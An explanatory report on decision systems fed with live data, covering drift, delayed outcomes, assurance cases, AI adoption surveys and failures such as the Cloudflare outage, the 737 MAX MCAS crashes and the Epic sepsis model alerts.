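# Decisions made by models fed with live data, and how to assure them

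## What a live-data decision system is

A live-data decision system is a computer system in which a model turns data arriving during operation into a decision, or into a recommendation that people usually follow. Banks use these systems to approve or block card payments while the customer waits. Hospitals use them to flag patients whose condition may be worsening, grid operators use them to match supply to demand, and public offices use them to select claims for checking. The model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers set the parameters by fitting the function to past cases, before the data it will act on exists.

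Developers test a model before they put it to use. Afterwards the inputs change, what the inputs mean may change, and in some systems the model changes too, so the original test becomes weaker evidence of how the system behaves now. Some engineers and regulators would approve one fixed version and review every change to it. Others would monitor the system statistically, keep updating the model and its safety argument together, or limit what the system may decide.

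### One decision, step by step

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) points out that the model is only one component of the system. A single card payment passes through the other components.

A customer enters her card number at an online shop. The shop's payment software, the source, sends the bank a message with the amount, the time, the merchant and the card. A data pipeline, the chain of programs that carries and prepares the data, joins this message to what the bank already stores about the card. It uses both to compute features, the numbers that the model takes as input, such as the amount compared with the card's usual amount, or the count of payments in the past hour. The model turns the full list of features, x, into a score, and a higher score means a higher estimated risk of fraud. The bank's software then takes an action, blocking the payment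 if the score exceeds a threshold that the bank has chosen and letting it through otherwise. The outcome comes last, often weeks later, when the cardholder disputes the payment or the period for disputes runs out. The outcome, y, is 1 for a fraud and 0 for an honest payment, and much of the literature calls it the label.

Some systems have no fixed threshold. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes one that raises the same small number of alerts each day for human investigators. The score needed to trigger an alert therefore depends on the day's other payments, so a payment that triggers an alert one day may not trigger one, with the same score, on a day with more high-scoring payments.

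### An invented example

The following card-fraud system is invented, with round numbers. Its model scores 1,000,000 payments a day, of which 0.2% are fraudulent. It blocks 80% of the frauds and 1% of the honest payments. Outcomes arrive after 45 days.

| Payments per day | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Honest | 9,980 | 988,020 | 998,000 |
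| Total | 11,580 | 988,420 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 11,580 blocks, 1,600 are correct, so the system's precision is 13.8%. Its recall, the share of frauds it blocks, is 80%. A working model can have precision this low because honest payments outnumber frauds by 499 to 1, so even a 1% error rate among honest payments produces about six wrongful blocks for each fraud stopped. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here because a system that blocked nothing would handle 99.8% of payments correctly, compared with 98.96% for this one.

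### Four arrangements that share the name

People speak of "live" or "real-time" models without specifying which part of the system changes in operation. Four arrangements need separating.

The simplest live-data decision system feeds live inputs to a frozen model, one whose parameters stay fixed after approval. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the example of a company that trains a cat detector, builds it into a cat door, installs the door in a customer's house and never updates it, so the door applies the same rule to each new visitor.

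Developers retrain a model by fitting it again on newer data, on a schedule or after an alarm. Fraud detection often works this way because new fraud keeps appearing. The system in *Streaming Active Learning Strategies* combines two classifiers, one fitted to recent alerts that investigators have checked and the other to outcomes that arrive late. A weight sets how much each contributes to the final score. A retrained model stays fixed until the next fitting, so its operators can, at least in principle, test each version before releasing it.

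Online learning removes that pause by updating the parameters after each new case or small batch. The cycle runs from input to prediction to outcome to update. The textbook's example is a trader who predicts tomorrow's stock price, trades on the prediction and learns by the end of that day whether the trade made money. Researchers commonly evaluate such models by test-then-train, in which the evaluator scores each prediction before the model learns from the case. The resulting score covers a succession of slightly different models. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) takes test-then-train as its starting point. An online learner can learn only from cases whose outcomes are known, so in the invented fraud system, tonight's update would draw on payments from 45 days ago.

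The last arrangement is an agent that looks up live information using a language model, which is a model trained on a great deal of text to predict the next word. Stroud (2026), in *Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future*, describes how developers wrap a language model in software called scaffolding, which gives it data from the field of use, access to tools and a structured workflow. Suppose such an agent decides refund requests by reading the shop's current refund policy and the customer's order. Its parameters may be fixed, like the cat door's. But the retrieved text contains instructions as well as facts, so when an employee rewrites the policy page, the agent's decisions can change within the minute, with no retraining. Stroud also lists memory among the usual layers of scaffolding, and an agent that stores notes on earlier cases can treat the next one differently without being refitted.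 Looking something up adds to the input x without altering the parameters, so it is not learning in the sense that matters for the other arrangements.

### Outcome delay

The outcome delay is the time between when a decision is made and when its outcome arrives. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls it a "blind period" and says it usually lasts days or weeks for card fraud and months to years for insurance claims, and sometimes lasts years for clinical predictions.

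Even within card fraud, the delay varies from case to case. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) reports that, in a working system, the bank blocked 1% of compromised cards within an hour of the first fraud, 30% within a day, and a large majority within a week to ten days. Some frauds surface only when a cardholder claims the money back through the bank (a chargeback). Card issuers set a deadline for chargebacks, which *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) notes puts an upper bound on the delay. Solozobov finds that payment firms commonly wait 120 days or more before they evaluate a fraud model. The invented 45 days fall between these figures, and are long for a typical stolen card but short for a firm that wants nearly all its disputes settled before it counts frauds.

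At 1,000,000 payments a day, a 45-day delay means that the outcomes of 45 million payments are unknown at any moment. If the model's recall fell from 80% to 60%, the system would let through 400 extra frauds a day, adding up to 18,000 before the first outcomes showing the drop arrived.

Some outcomes are never observed. For example, a lender does not learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. This is one of several ways decisions alter the data.

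### Three kinds of drift

Drift is a change over time in the data that a deployed model meets. To define its kinds, treat every case as a pair (x, y) and let P(x, y) be the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, that is, how often each combination occurs. Probability theory allows a split into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x)

The first factor, P(x), is how often the input x occurs. The second, P(y | x), is how likely the outcome y is among cases with that input. A fraud model in effect estimates P(y = 1 | x).

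Input drift, also called covariate shift, is a change in P(x) while P(y | x) stays the same. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives the example of a growing economy, in which rising wages bring a lender more applicants with high incomes. This is pure input drift only if a given income still implies the same chance of repayment. If prices rise with wages, the same income buys less, so P(y | x) has changed too.

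Base-rate drift, usually called label shift or prior probability shift in the literature, is a change in how common the outcome is while the distribution of cases within each outcome stays the same. It is easier to state with the factors the other way round, P(x, y) = P(y) P(x | y), because only P(y) changes. For example, influenza causes the same symptoms in January as in July, but many more of the people in a doctor's waiting room have it in January.

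In concept drift, P(y | x) itself changes, so the same input implies a different probability of the outcome. After a sudden recession, for example, a loan applicant with the same salary, job and debts as last year's applicant is less likely to repay, and nothing on the application form shows it.

Souza, dos Reis and colleagues (2020) stress in *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* that these definitions overlap, because a change in P(y) can alter P(y | x) even when each class behaves exactly as before. In the fraud example, suppose x records only whether the system blocked the payment, and the share of frauds doubles to 0.4% while thieves, honest customers and the model behave as before. The system now blocks 3,200 frauds and 9,960 honest payments, and the chance that a blocked payment is fraudulent rises from 13.8% to 24.3%. When P(y | x) changes, it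 is therefore useful to check whether a new base rate accounts for the change. Any change it doesn't account for is concept drift in the narrower sense.

Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, try to separate the kinds of shift by cause. They confine covariate shift to problems where the inputs determine the outcome, and prior probability shift to problems where the outcome determines the inputs, as a disease determines symptoms. They put card fraud in the first group, which would rule out base-rate drift there by definition. That seems too strict, because a thief with a stolen card produces the unusual payments, so it is at least as natural to say that fraud determines the inputs. Solozobov also counts prior probability shift among the drifts that affect fraud systems. Real card data mix the kinds in any case. *Dataset shift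 quantification for credit card fraud detection* (2019) notes that customers' buying habits evolve while fraudsters change their techniques.

The literature uses "concept drift" loosely. The 2020 survey *Learning under Concept Drift* applies the term to any change in the joint distribution, and a growing number of papers do the same.

### Assurance, and what a test can support

Assurance is justified confidence, backed by evidence that others can check, that a system meets stated requirements in use. An assurance case is the structured argument that links a claim, such as "safe enough for this use", to evidence and assumptions. The international vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), requires a claim to be either true or false, to set limits on a defined property, and to hold for a stated duration under stated conditions. It also requires the argument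 to be sound, meaning that its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. These definitions apply to live-data systems, but the standard excludes the assurance of services in continuing operation and so gives no procedure for keeping a case true from day to day.

Stroud uses the yearly test of a British car as an example. The certificate from April 2026 records a pass at 57,440 miles, lists a nail in a tyre and a cracked lamp, and expires a year later. The inspector saw the car on only one day, so confidence in its condition on other days depends on an assumption about how fast cars wear.

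The usual evidence for a model has the same structure. Developers set aside part of their data, fit the model to the rest, and measure its errors on the held-out part. Suppose the bank claims that for the next twelve months the system will block at least 75% of frauds and at most 1.5% of honest payments, based on a held-out test in which it blocked 80% and 1%. The test estimates the model's average error over the distribution that produced the test data, P_test(x, y), while the claim is about its average error over P_later(x, y). These averages are equal if the two distributions are the same, but can differ by any amount if they are not, and a larger test does not reduce that difference. With 2,000 frauds in the test, the 80% has a margin of error of roughly two percentage points from chance alone. Ten times as many frauds would shrink that margin to about half a point, but the test would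 still be estimating last year's recall.

According to the textbook chapter, it is impossible to learn a reliable classifier without some assumption about how the two distributions relate. For example, the correct label for every picture of a cat could change to "dog" overnight while the pictures stayed the same. Nobody expects this, but the assumption that it won't happen is the kind that must be written down in an assurance case.

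How closely the later data must match the test data depends on the claim. Prati and de Faria point out that recall and the share of honest payments that pass do not depend on the base rate, but precision does. If the number of frauds doubles and they otherwise look the same, the bank's claim about 75% and 1.5% still holds, but a claim about precision would need a new calculation.

How much the mismatch matters in practice varies a good deal. Test data is commonly held out at random, so cases from the same weeks, devices and people appear in both the training and test data, and the two resemble each other about as closely as possible. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) trained 112 configurations of a sensor-based classifier and compared a random split with harder ones. Median precision was 0.992 on the random split, 0.797 on devices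 absent from training and 0.532 on people absent from training. Among the 83 configurations that did best on the random split, those that scored higher on it tended to score lower on new devices and people. These figures don't measure the effect of the passage of time.

The effect of time can be much smaller. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) studied models that predict clicks on advertisements, and measured how often a model ranks a clicked advertisement above an unclicked one. Testing on a random split overstated this figure by about 0.014 compared with testing on the nearest later day. From a second starting date, the difference was below 0.001 in either direction. Nobody could have told from the random split alone which period was stable.

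*Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI* (2025) therefore recommends checking whether the data change over time before splitting them, or at least testing on the most recent cases. This is sensible, but outcome delay limits how recent the test cases can be. A test case needs a known outcome, so in the invented fraud system the newest payment usable in a test is 45 days old.

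## Why more decisions are handed to models fed with live data

Organisations delegate decisions to models despite these limits on testing, often because people can't feasibly make the decisions themselves. Some decisions must be made faster than a person can manage, some are too numerous for any staff to handle, and some rely on information that is worthless a few hours later. Cheap sensors also provide more and more data, and firms that decide slowly lose business to faster ones.

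### Too fast and too many for people

The invented fraud system scores 1,000,000 payments a day, about 12 every second, while the customers wait. If investigators checked every payment instead, at three minutes each, they would work 50,000 hours a day. That would take 6,250 people on eight-hour shifts, and every customer would wait at least three minutes.

Only a decision made at the moment of payment can stop the money from leaving. The bank could instead let payments through and check them afterwards, but thieves keep spending in the meantime. In the working system described earlier, the bank blocked few compromised cards within an hour of the first fraud.

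Suppose the bank employs 100 investigators, who together can check 16,000 payments a day. If they pick payments at random, they check 1.6% of the day's payments and find about 32 of the 2,000 frauds. If they check the payments that the model blocked, they have time for all 11,580 and find 1,600 frauds, fifty times as many.

Experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, are a more extreme case. According to the *Foresight review of big data* (2014), commissioned by the British engineering-safety charity Lloyd's Register Foundation, 0.001% of their sensor data amounts to 25 petabytes (25 million gigabytes) a year. Nobody could store all the data for a person to sort later, so the equipment has to choose what to keep as the data arrive.

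Trading combines both pressures, since a price can change many times while a person is reading it. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Foresight review of robotics and autonomous systems* (2016) gives financial exchanges as its example of a place where autonomous systems act without a robot. A later section covers how such systems can together bring a market down.

### Information that goes stale

In other settings a person would have time to decide, but the information expires first. Weather services use ensemble forecasting, in which they run a weather model many times from slightly different starting conditions and take the share of runs that produce a storm as its probability. In 2014 Lloyd's Register Foundation reproduced part of a fifty-run forecast, made four days before storms hit Britain on 24 December 2013 and left 75,000 homes without power. Four days is long enough to move repair crews.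 But a newer forecast soon replaces each one, so a power company that spent a day checking a forecast by hand would be checking an old one. (Weather models of that period were mostly simulations of atmospheric physics, not functions fitted to past cases, but their users faced the same deadline.)

Electricity grids leave less time for decisions, because they store little energy and operators must keep generation matched to demand from moment to moment. A forecast of demand at six o'clock is useless by seven. The "smart grid" that engineers were planning in 2014 would use near-real-time measurements of what suppliers and consumers were doing. Lloyd's Register Foundation expected households to manage their own demand by 2019, and the smart grid to be optimised between 2024 and 2034.

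Prices also go out of date when stock and competitors' offers change during the day. A retailer with 50,000 products cannot have staff review every price each hour, so it has to let software set prices if it wants to update them hourly.

### Cheap sensors and connected equipment

Engineers used to service machines at fixed intervals. They rarely inspected them in between, because inspecting by hand was expensive and meant stopping the machine. Predictive maintenance replaces the fixed interval with an estimate of when a given part will fail. Sensors on the machine take measurements, which an onboard computer condenses and transmits. Software on shore or at a depot combines them with maintenance logs, operating history and design data, and raises an alert when the pattern resembles an approaching fault. Mechanics then inspect the part, and their findings go back into the data.

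Engineers now often organise this around a digital twin, a computer model of one particular machine kept up to date with sensor readings. The 2014 review argued, without relying on the term, that engineering should deliver two products, the physical asset and a digital one.

Sensors encourage people to delegate decisions to software. When readings arrive every second, people can look only at summaries and alerts, so software already decides what they see. The machine may also be out of reach. A ship can spend months at sea with a satellite link that fails in bad weather, and a Lloyd's Register Foundation review concluded that some processing has to happen on board. The review also describes automated systems on large oilfields that do more than advise engineers. They use live data from the wells to rebalance pressures themselves, which quickly compensates for equipment failures.

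The review forecast that within five years models would predict machine failures. By 2026 this was common. *The AI Safety Paradox* (Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues, 2026), a review of 333 sources, lists fault detection and predictive maintenance among the widespread uses of artificial intelligence (AI) in critical infrastructure. Wide use does not show how many of these systems order repairs rather than only suggest them.

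### Competition

The 2014 review warned that companies and countries that failed to master large, fast data would be outthought and outflanked. Two years later, Lloyd's Register Foundation called the drivers of autonomous systems "primarily economic", though it also counted removing workers from dangerous and tedious jobs as a benefit.

A firm that makes decisions slowly can end up with worse business as well as less of it. Suppose one lender answers applicants in seconds and a competitor takes two days. Good applicants accept the first offer, so the slower lender is left with more of the people the faster one refused. A slow trader has a similar problem, because others accept its out-of-date prices mainly when those prices are wrong in their favour. A slower firm therefore has a reason to automate even if it thinks its staff judge better than a model.

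Coldicutt and colleagues find that the same pressure to deploy new technology quickly can displace both governance and assurance. A firm that waits six months for better evidence bears all the losses from the delay, but if it deploys a poorly tested model, its customers bear some of the harm.

### How advice becomes a decision

Officially, many of these systems only make recommendations. In practice, a recommendation can become a decision without anyone approving the change, and the hypothetical fraud system can illustrate how this happens.

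The first mechanism is the default, which is what happens if nobody intervenes. When the model blocks a payment, the payment stays blocked until an investigator releases it. With 100 investigators, the bank can review every block. If it cuts the team to 40, they can review 6,400 blocks a day, and the other 5,180, nearly half, stay in place without review, even though the written procedure still gives people the final say.

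Workload also determines which decisions people see. Investigators review blocked payments because there are few enough of them. Nobody reviews the 988,420 payments that the model approves each day, almost 99% of the total, so those approvals are final, and the 400 frauds among them go unnoticed until their outcomes arrive.

Finally, the organisation loses the ability to work without the model. Forty investigators picking payments at random would find about 13 of the 2,000 daily frauds, so switching the model off is no longer a realistic response to doubts about it. The bank could hire more people, but they would need training, and the staff who remembered the old procedure may have left. The 2016 review describes a related difficulty: when a machine unexpectedly hands back control, operators who have not been following events decide badly. It also warns that operators who neither understand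 the situation nor trust the machine may override it with catastrophic results. Experiments on over-reliance and loss of skill appear under the case for limiting what a system may decide.

How often staff depart from a system's recommendations helps show whether it advises or decides. A low rate may mean that the model is good or that nobody is checking. The bank could find out which by having investigators judge a random sample of payments without seeing the model's answers, then comparing their judgments with the model's.

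### What the adoption surveys count

The U.S. Census Bureau surveys American firms every two weeks and has asked about AI since October 2023. Until November 2025, it asked whether the firm had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". It then asked about use in "any of its business functions", which includes marketing, administration and finance. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms*, the measured rate had climbed to about 10% under the old question and rose to 17% under the new one, without a surge in actual use.

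When asked the new question, between 17% and 20% of U.S. firms reported using AI from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). In early May the rate was 19.8% for all firms, 33.9% in finance and insurance, and about 14% in retail. Large firms have adopted AI faster. Averaging six successive surveys at a time, Willison (2026) found in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* that use among firms with at least 250 employees rose from around 30% in February to 40.7% in October.

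According to that page, the wording changed again on 19 October 2026, following an executive order. The questionnaire now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI. Its examples now include forecasting and pricing, whereas earlier versions listed techniques such as machine learning and voice recognition. Firms that had not thought of their pricing software as AI may now answer yes, so a rise after that date could again be partly due to the new wording.

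Firms seem to predict their own AI use well. At the start of 2025, about 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and the share using it at the end of June matched (Federal Reserve, 2026).

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyses a supplement to the same survey, which is the best source on what firms do with AI. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 18% of firms used AI in some business function. Weighting firms by their number of employees raises this to 32%, because large firms use it more. The most common functions among users were sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). Production, distribution and sourcing, where sensors and live inventory data matter most, were among the least common. Where workers used generative AI, the most common task was writing or editing (85%). Much of the measured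 adoption therefore has little to do with decisions based on live data.

About 117,000 firms responded to the supplement, but they were only around 10% of those approached, and a large sample doesn't correct for differences between firms that answer and firms that don't.

It also asks about workers' tasks, which touches on delegation. The abstract of *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* states that 66% of users rely on AI solely to augment tasks, meaning to help workers do them. According to TechInformed's *Google finds that Gemini is reaching majority of jobs*, that figure covers only firms that reported some effect on workers' tasks. Of the firms that had replaced tasks, 71% had replaced only a small number. In an earlier Census survey, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues found that about 27% of AI-using firms were replacing some worker tasks. A replaced task may not involve a decision, since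 drafting a letter also counts as a task.

Other surveys report much higher rates of use. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms actively use AI. Yet the executives' own use averaged only 1.5 hours a week, so a firm can count as a user even if it uses AI very little.

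### How much agents may decide

Several surveys in 2026 covered authority more directly, though only for agents. *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, summarizes the two British financial regulators' research on 196 firms, of which 86% use AI and 80% already deploy agents. *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026), a press release from the consultancy EY, covers 1,754 business and government leaders. *Only 10% of companies allow AI agents to make decisions without a human*, from the Russian trade publication Sostav, reports a Tata Consultancy Services survey of more than 1,300 executives in 25 countries. MH&L's *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI* reports a survey for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation.

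| Reported by | Share of | What counts as delegation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis Silkin | UK financial firms | Agents with broad autonomy | 2% |
| Lewis Silkin | UK financial firms | Agents that approve customer outcomes, trade or start payments, including planned ones | Under 10% |
| EY | Organisations in many sectors | Agents that make or approve material business decisions | 41% |
| EY | Organisations in many sectors | Agents that start financial transactions | 21% |
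| Sostav | Companies in 12 industries | Agents that decide in several functions without human approval | 10% |
| MH&L | Small-business workers who use AI | Automating workflows with minimal human involvement | 6% |

The 2% and the 41% can both be right, because a company with one agent that approves routine supplier invoices could count towards the 41% without calling the agent broadly autonomous. The two surveys also had different respondents, and regulated banks have more reason for caution than the average company. EY's figure is somewhat more doubtful, because "make or approve" covers very different degrees of authority and EY sells advice on governing such systems. The regulators' survey measures one sector more directly, and in it most agents recommend actions while people keep responsibility. But its answers are self-reported, and people could be responsible on paper and still leave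 decisions unexamined, like the 5,180 blocks above.

A larger gap is that these questions cover only agents. The invented bank's fraud model is an ordinary classifier, so the bank could truthfully report that it has no agent that blocks payments, even though the classifier blocks 11,580 a day. The surveys therefore miss some of the oldest and most fully delegated decisions. They also don't separate agents that act on live information from those that work on stored documents. Overall, the evidence is good on how widely firms use AI but weak on how much they let it decide.

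### What firms have gained

The case for delegating decisions to models is strongest where nobody would otherwise make them, as with payments that would go unchecked. Weather forecasting has perhaps the best record of public benefit. In 2014 Lloyd's Register Foundation said that faster computers and finer sensing had made forecasts much more accurate, and that the resulting warnings had saved lives and property, but it gave no figures.

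Measured firm-wide gains are small so far. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. The executives surveyed predicted an average productivity gain of 1.4% over the next three. Bonney and colleagues find that firms using AI more broadly perform better commercially, but this may be because successful firms have more money to spend on it. EY reports that 64% of organisations able to monitor, detect and recover from errors across most of their agents name time or cost savings among the main benefits, compared with 39% of other organisations. EY acknowledges that this is a correlation.

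A firm-wide productivity average doesn't show whether a particular live-data system is worthwhile, because it combines uses as different as fraud detection and email drafting. A fraud model could save a bank a lot of money without changing the productivity figure its executives report. A better test is to compare the model with the earlier practice on the same cases, counting both the frauds let through and the honest customers refused.

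### What engineers expected of assurance

Both foresight reviews anticipated the assurance problem as well as the growth. In 2014 Lloyd's Register Foundation noted that the energy and transport industries had no clear guidelines for assuring analytics in operation. It proposed certifying the whole processing chain, not only the input data.

The 2016 review looked more closely at systems that learn. Certification normally tests a system against a specification of how it should perform, but a system that learns in operation may learn something that undermines the performance it was certified for. One remedy was to let the system learn only offline, then switch learning off before testing and leave it off. Lloyd's Register Foundation noted that this gives up some of the technology's potential, and that even a fixed system may meet situations nobody tested. It expected assurance processes for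 learning systems to emerge between 2021 and 2026. At the end of that period, Coldicutt and colleagues found a growing body of applied frameworks, but judged that the increasing use of general-purpose AI in critical infrastructure was likely to create risks that current assurance methods cannot handle.

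## How changing, faulty or manipulated data defeats a tested model

A model with faulty inputs usually keeps producing answers, because it returns a value for any list of numbers of the right length, whether or not the numbers describe anything real. For example, a fraud model given meaningless data still produces a score, and that score looks like any other.

Suppose a fault in the invented bank's pipeline sets the count of payments in the past hour to zero for every card. Zero is an ordinary value for this feature, so no program rejects it. But a thief on a spending spree now looks to the model like a customer making one purchase, and the model's recall falls from 80% to 50%. An extra 600 frauds go through each day. If the model blocks honest payments at the same rate as before, total blocks fall from 11,580 a day to 10,980, a drop of 5% that could be mistaken for normal variation. Investigators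 who check the blocks would find that 9.1% are frauds instead of 13.8%, but that share would also fall if thieves had become less active.

### Faults in the data pipeline

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes the common faults using the example of a music-streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. A field such as age may arrive empty more often than it used to. A join, the step that matches a customer's record in one table to a record in another, may fail, so the model loses every feature from the second table. A daily summary may not refresh, so the model receives last week's listening figures, or a stream of events may run some minutes behind. A lookup table may change, so the same payment method is assigned a different type. An update may reach only part of the system, leaving two definitions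 of one feature in use at once.

Pipelines tend to hide these faults. Most models cannot accept missing values, so the pipeline replaces them with a typical value before the model receives the data. In an example from Leest and colleagues, every missing age becomes 33.

A fault can also look like a real change in the customers. If subscribers listen less, their recorded activity falls and more of them leave. Recorded activity also falls if a join fails and the pipeline fills the gaps with zeros, but the subscribers are no more likely to leave than before. Leest and colleagues simulated a failed join that zeroed the activity of half the users. They then estimated the model's F1 score, a measure that combines precision and recall, with a standard method that assumes the population has changed. The method's average error was 0.16, compared with 0.09 when they assumed nothing had changed.

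The size of a change in the data does not reliably predict how much damage it does. Leest and colleagues note that losing a whole group of columns may have little effect, while a short delay in one important feature may do serious harm.

*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) warns that a routine update to a hospital's records software can unintentionally change the definition of a variable. A hospital may also adopt a more sensitive blood test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. The new test detects smaller amounts, so "troponin detected" no longer implies what it did before. Every value in the record is still correct, so a check for missing or impossible values finds nothing.

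### The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025

A single fault in a live pipeline caused an obvious failure in one version of Cloudflare's software and a silent one in another. Cloudflare, which runs a network that passes traffic between websites and their visitors, published a detailed account within hours (Cloudflare, 2025). It uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot (an automated program), and its customers use the scores to decide which visitors to block.

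The model depends on a "feature file", a list of the request traits it uses. A database query rebuilt this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent each new version to its entire network. The speed was reasonable because the people who run bots change their tactics quickly.

At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on the database. The query looked up a table's columns by the table's name without specifying a database, which had worked because it had access to only one. The change gave it access to a second database, which contained the underlying tables, so it listed features more than once. The model used about 60 features, and the software that ran it reserved memory in advance for at most 200. The faulty file exceeded that limit.

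Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old proxy, the program that handles each request, to a new one when an error occurred. The new proxy had no instructions for handling the error, so it crashed, and visitors saw an error page. The old proxy kept running and reported no error, but it gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers who used the scores to block bots therefore turned away large numbers of real visitors.

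Even the obvious failure took a long time to diagnose. Cloudflare's timeline puts the first errors on customer traffic at 11:28, and an automated test detected them at 11:31. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), based on outside monitoring, also dates the start of the failures to about 11:30. Engineers did not stop the faulty files until 14:24. Only part of the database had the new permissions at first, so each five-minute cycle could produce either a good file or a bad one, and the network kept recovering and failing again. The team suspected an attack, and grew more suspicious because Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, happened to go down at the same time.

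Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, after engineers restored an earlier version of the file. If the proxy had kept the last good file whenever a new one exceeded the limit, it would have run on slightly outdated features instead of crashing. Testing the model on held-out requests could not have revealed this failure, because the model had not changed. Testers would have had to feed an oversized file to the surrounding software. Cloudflare has since promised to check the files it generates itself as strictly as those it receives from users.

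### Dependence on one sensor

A bad input can cause a system to fail even if the system does not learn. The Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that entered service in 2017, had a flight-control program called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) that followed rules engineers had written by hand. Its critical input was the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. A wing loses lift if this angle becomes too large, so MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the reading was too high.

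The Boeing 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS, software that could automatically push the nose down, used only one on any given flight. On 29 October 2018, on Lion Air flight 610 from Jakarta, that sensor gave readings about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down although the wing was flying normally. The pilots brought it back up, and MCAS, still receiving the false reading, pushed it down again. This happened many times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, a false reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which also crashed, killing 157 people.

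MCAS followed its rule on both flights. Tests with working sensors would have shown it behaving correctly, and more of them would only have added confidence. The weakness appears when testers supply a false sensor reading and leave it in place.

Boeing's redesigned program compares the two sensors and does not act if they disagree. Suppose that each sensor gives a badly false reading on one flight in 100,000. A program that relies on one sensor will act on false data that often. A program that needs two sensors to agree will act on false data only if both fail on the same flight, which happens once in 10 billion flights if they fail independently. Real sensors are not fully independent, because ice or a repeated maintenance mistake can affect both. When two sensors disagree, the program also cannot determine which one is right, so it has to switch itself off. If it has three sensors, it can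 follow the majority.

The invented bank could have used the same approach by computing its hourly payment count from two separate data stores. The two counts would then have disagreed as soon as one went to zero.

### Drift with every component working

A system can also get worse while its data are accurate and its software works as designed. The simplest case is base-rate drift. Let π be the share of payments that are fraudulent, r the model's recall and f the share of honest payments it blocks. Its precision is

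precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

The invented system has r = 80% and f = 1%. Halve the fraud rate from 0.2% to 0.1% and leave the model alone:

| Per day | Fraud rate 0.2% | Fraud rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds blocked | 1,600 | 800 |
| Honest payments blocked | 9,980 | 9,990 |
| All blocks | 11,580 | 10,790 |
| Precision | 13.8% | 7.4% |

The bank blocks half as many fraudulent payments as before, but its total blocks fall by only 7%, because most of the payments it blocked were already honest ones. It now blocks more than twelve honest payments for each fraud it stops, up from about six.

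Whether this matters depends on costs. Suppose each fraud stopped saves the bank $100 and each wrongful block costs it $10 in staff time and lost business. At the old fraud rate, the system saves $160,000 a day and costs $99,800. At the new rate, it saves $80,000 and costs $99,900, so the fall in fraud has made the system lose money at its present threshold.

Drift is harmful when it raises a model's error or cost beyond a stated tolerance, so the bank has to state the tolerance first. At the lower fraud rate, the bank would break a promise to keep precision above 10%, though its earlier claim about recall and wrongful blocks still holds.

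### The Epic sepsis model

The best-documented example of a live-data model whose alerts changed suddenly comes from hospitals. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital records software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes from data in the record. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, this first version was a regression with static coefficients, which makes it a frozen model.

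*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted a sepsis model's alerts as COVID-19 arrived. It used scores from four health systems between November 2019 and April 2020, and lined up the hospitals by the week of their first COVID-19 case. A score of 6 or more counted as an alert, with at most one alert per patient per day. On an average day three weeks before the first case, 953 of 10,159 patients (9%) triggered an alert. On an average day three weeks after it, 1,363 of 6,634 (21%) did, so alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

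Part of the rise in the percentage came from hospitals cancelling planned operations, which left a sicker group of patients. But even if none of the patients who stayed away would have triggered an alert, the percentage would have risen only to 14%. The rest of the rise came from new patients or from changes in the patients' condition.

The University of Michigan's hospital turned off its sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the committee that made the decision, write that the pandemic had fundamentally changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. This is concept drift, because the same fever now often indicated a viral infection.

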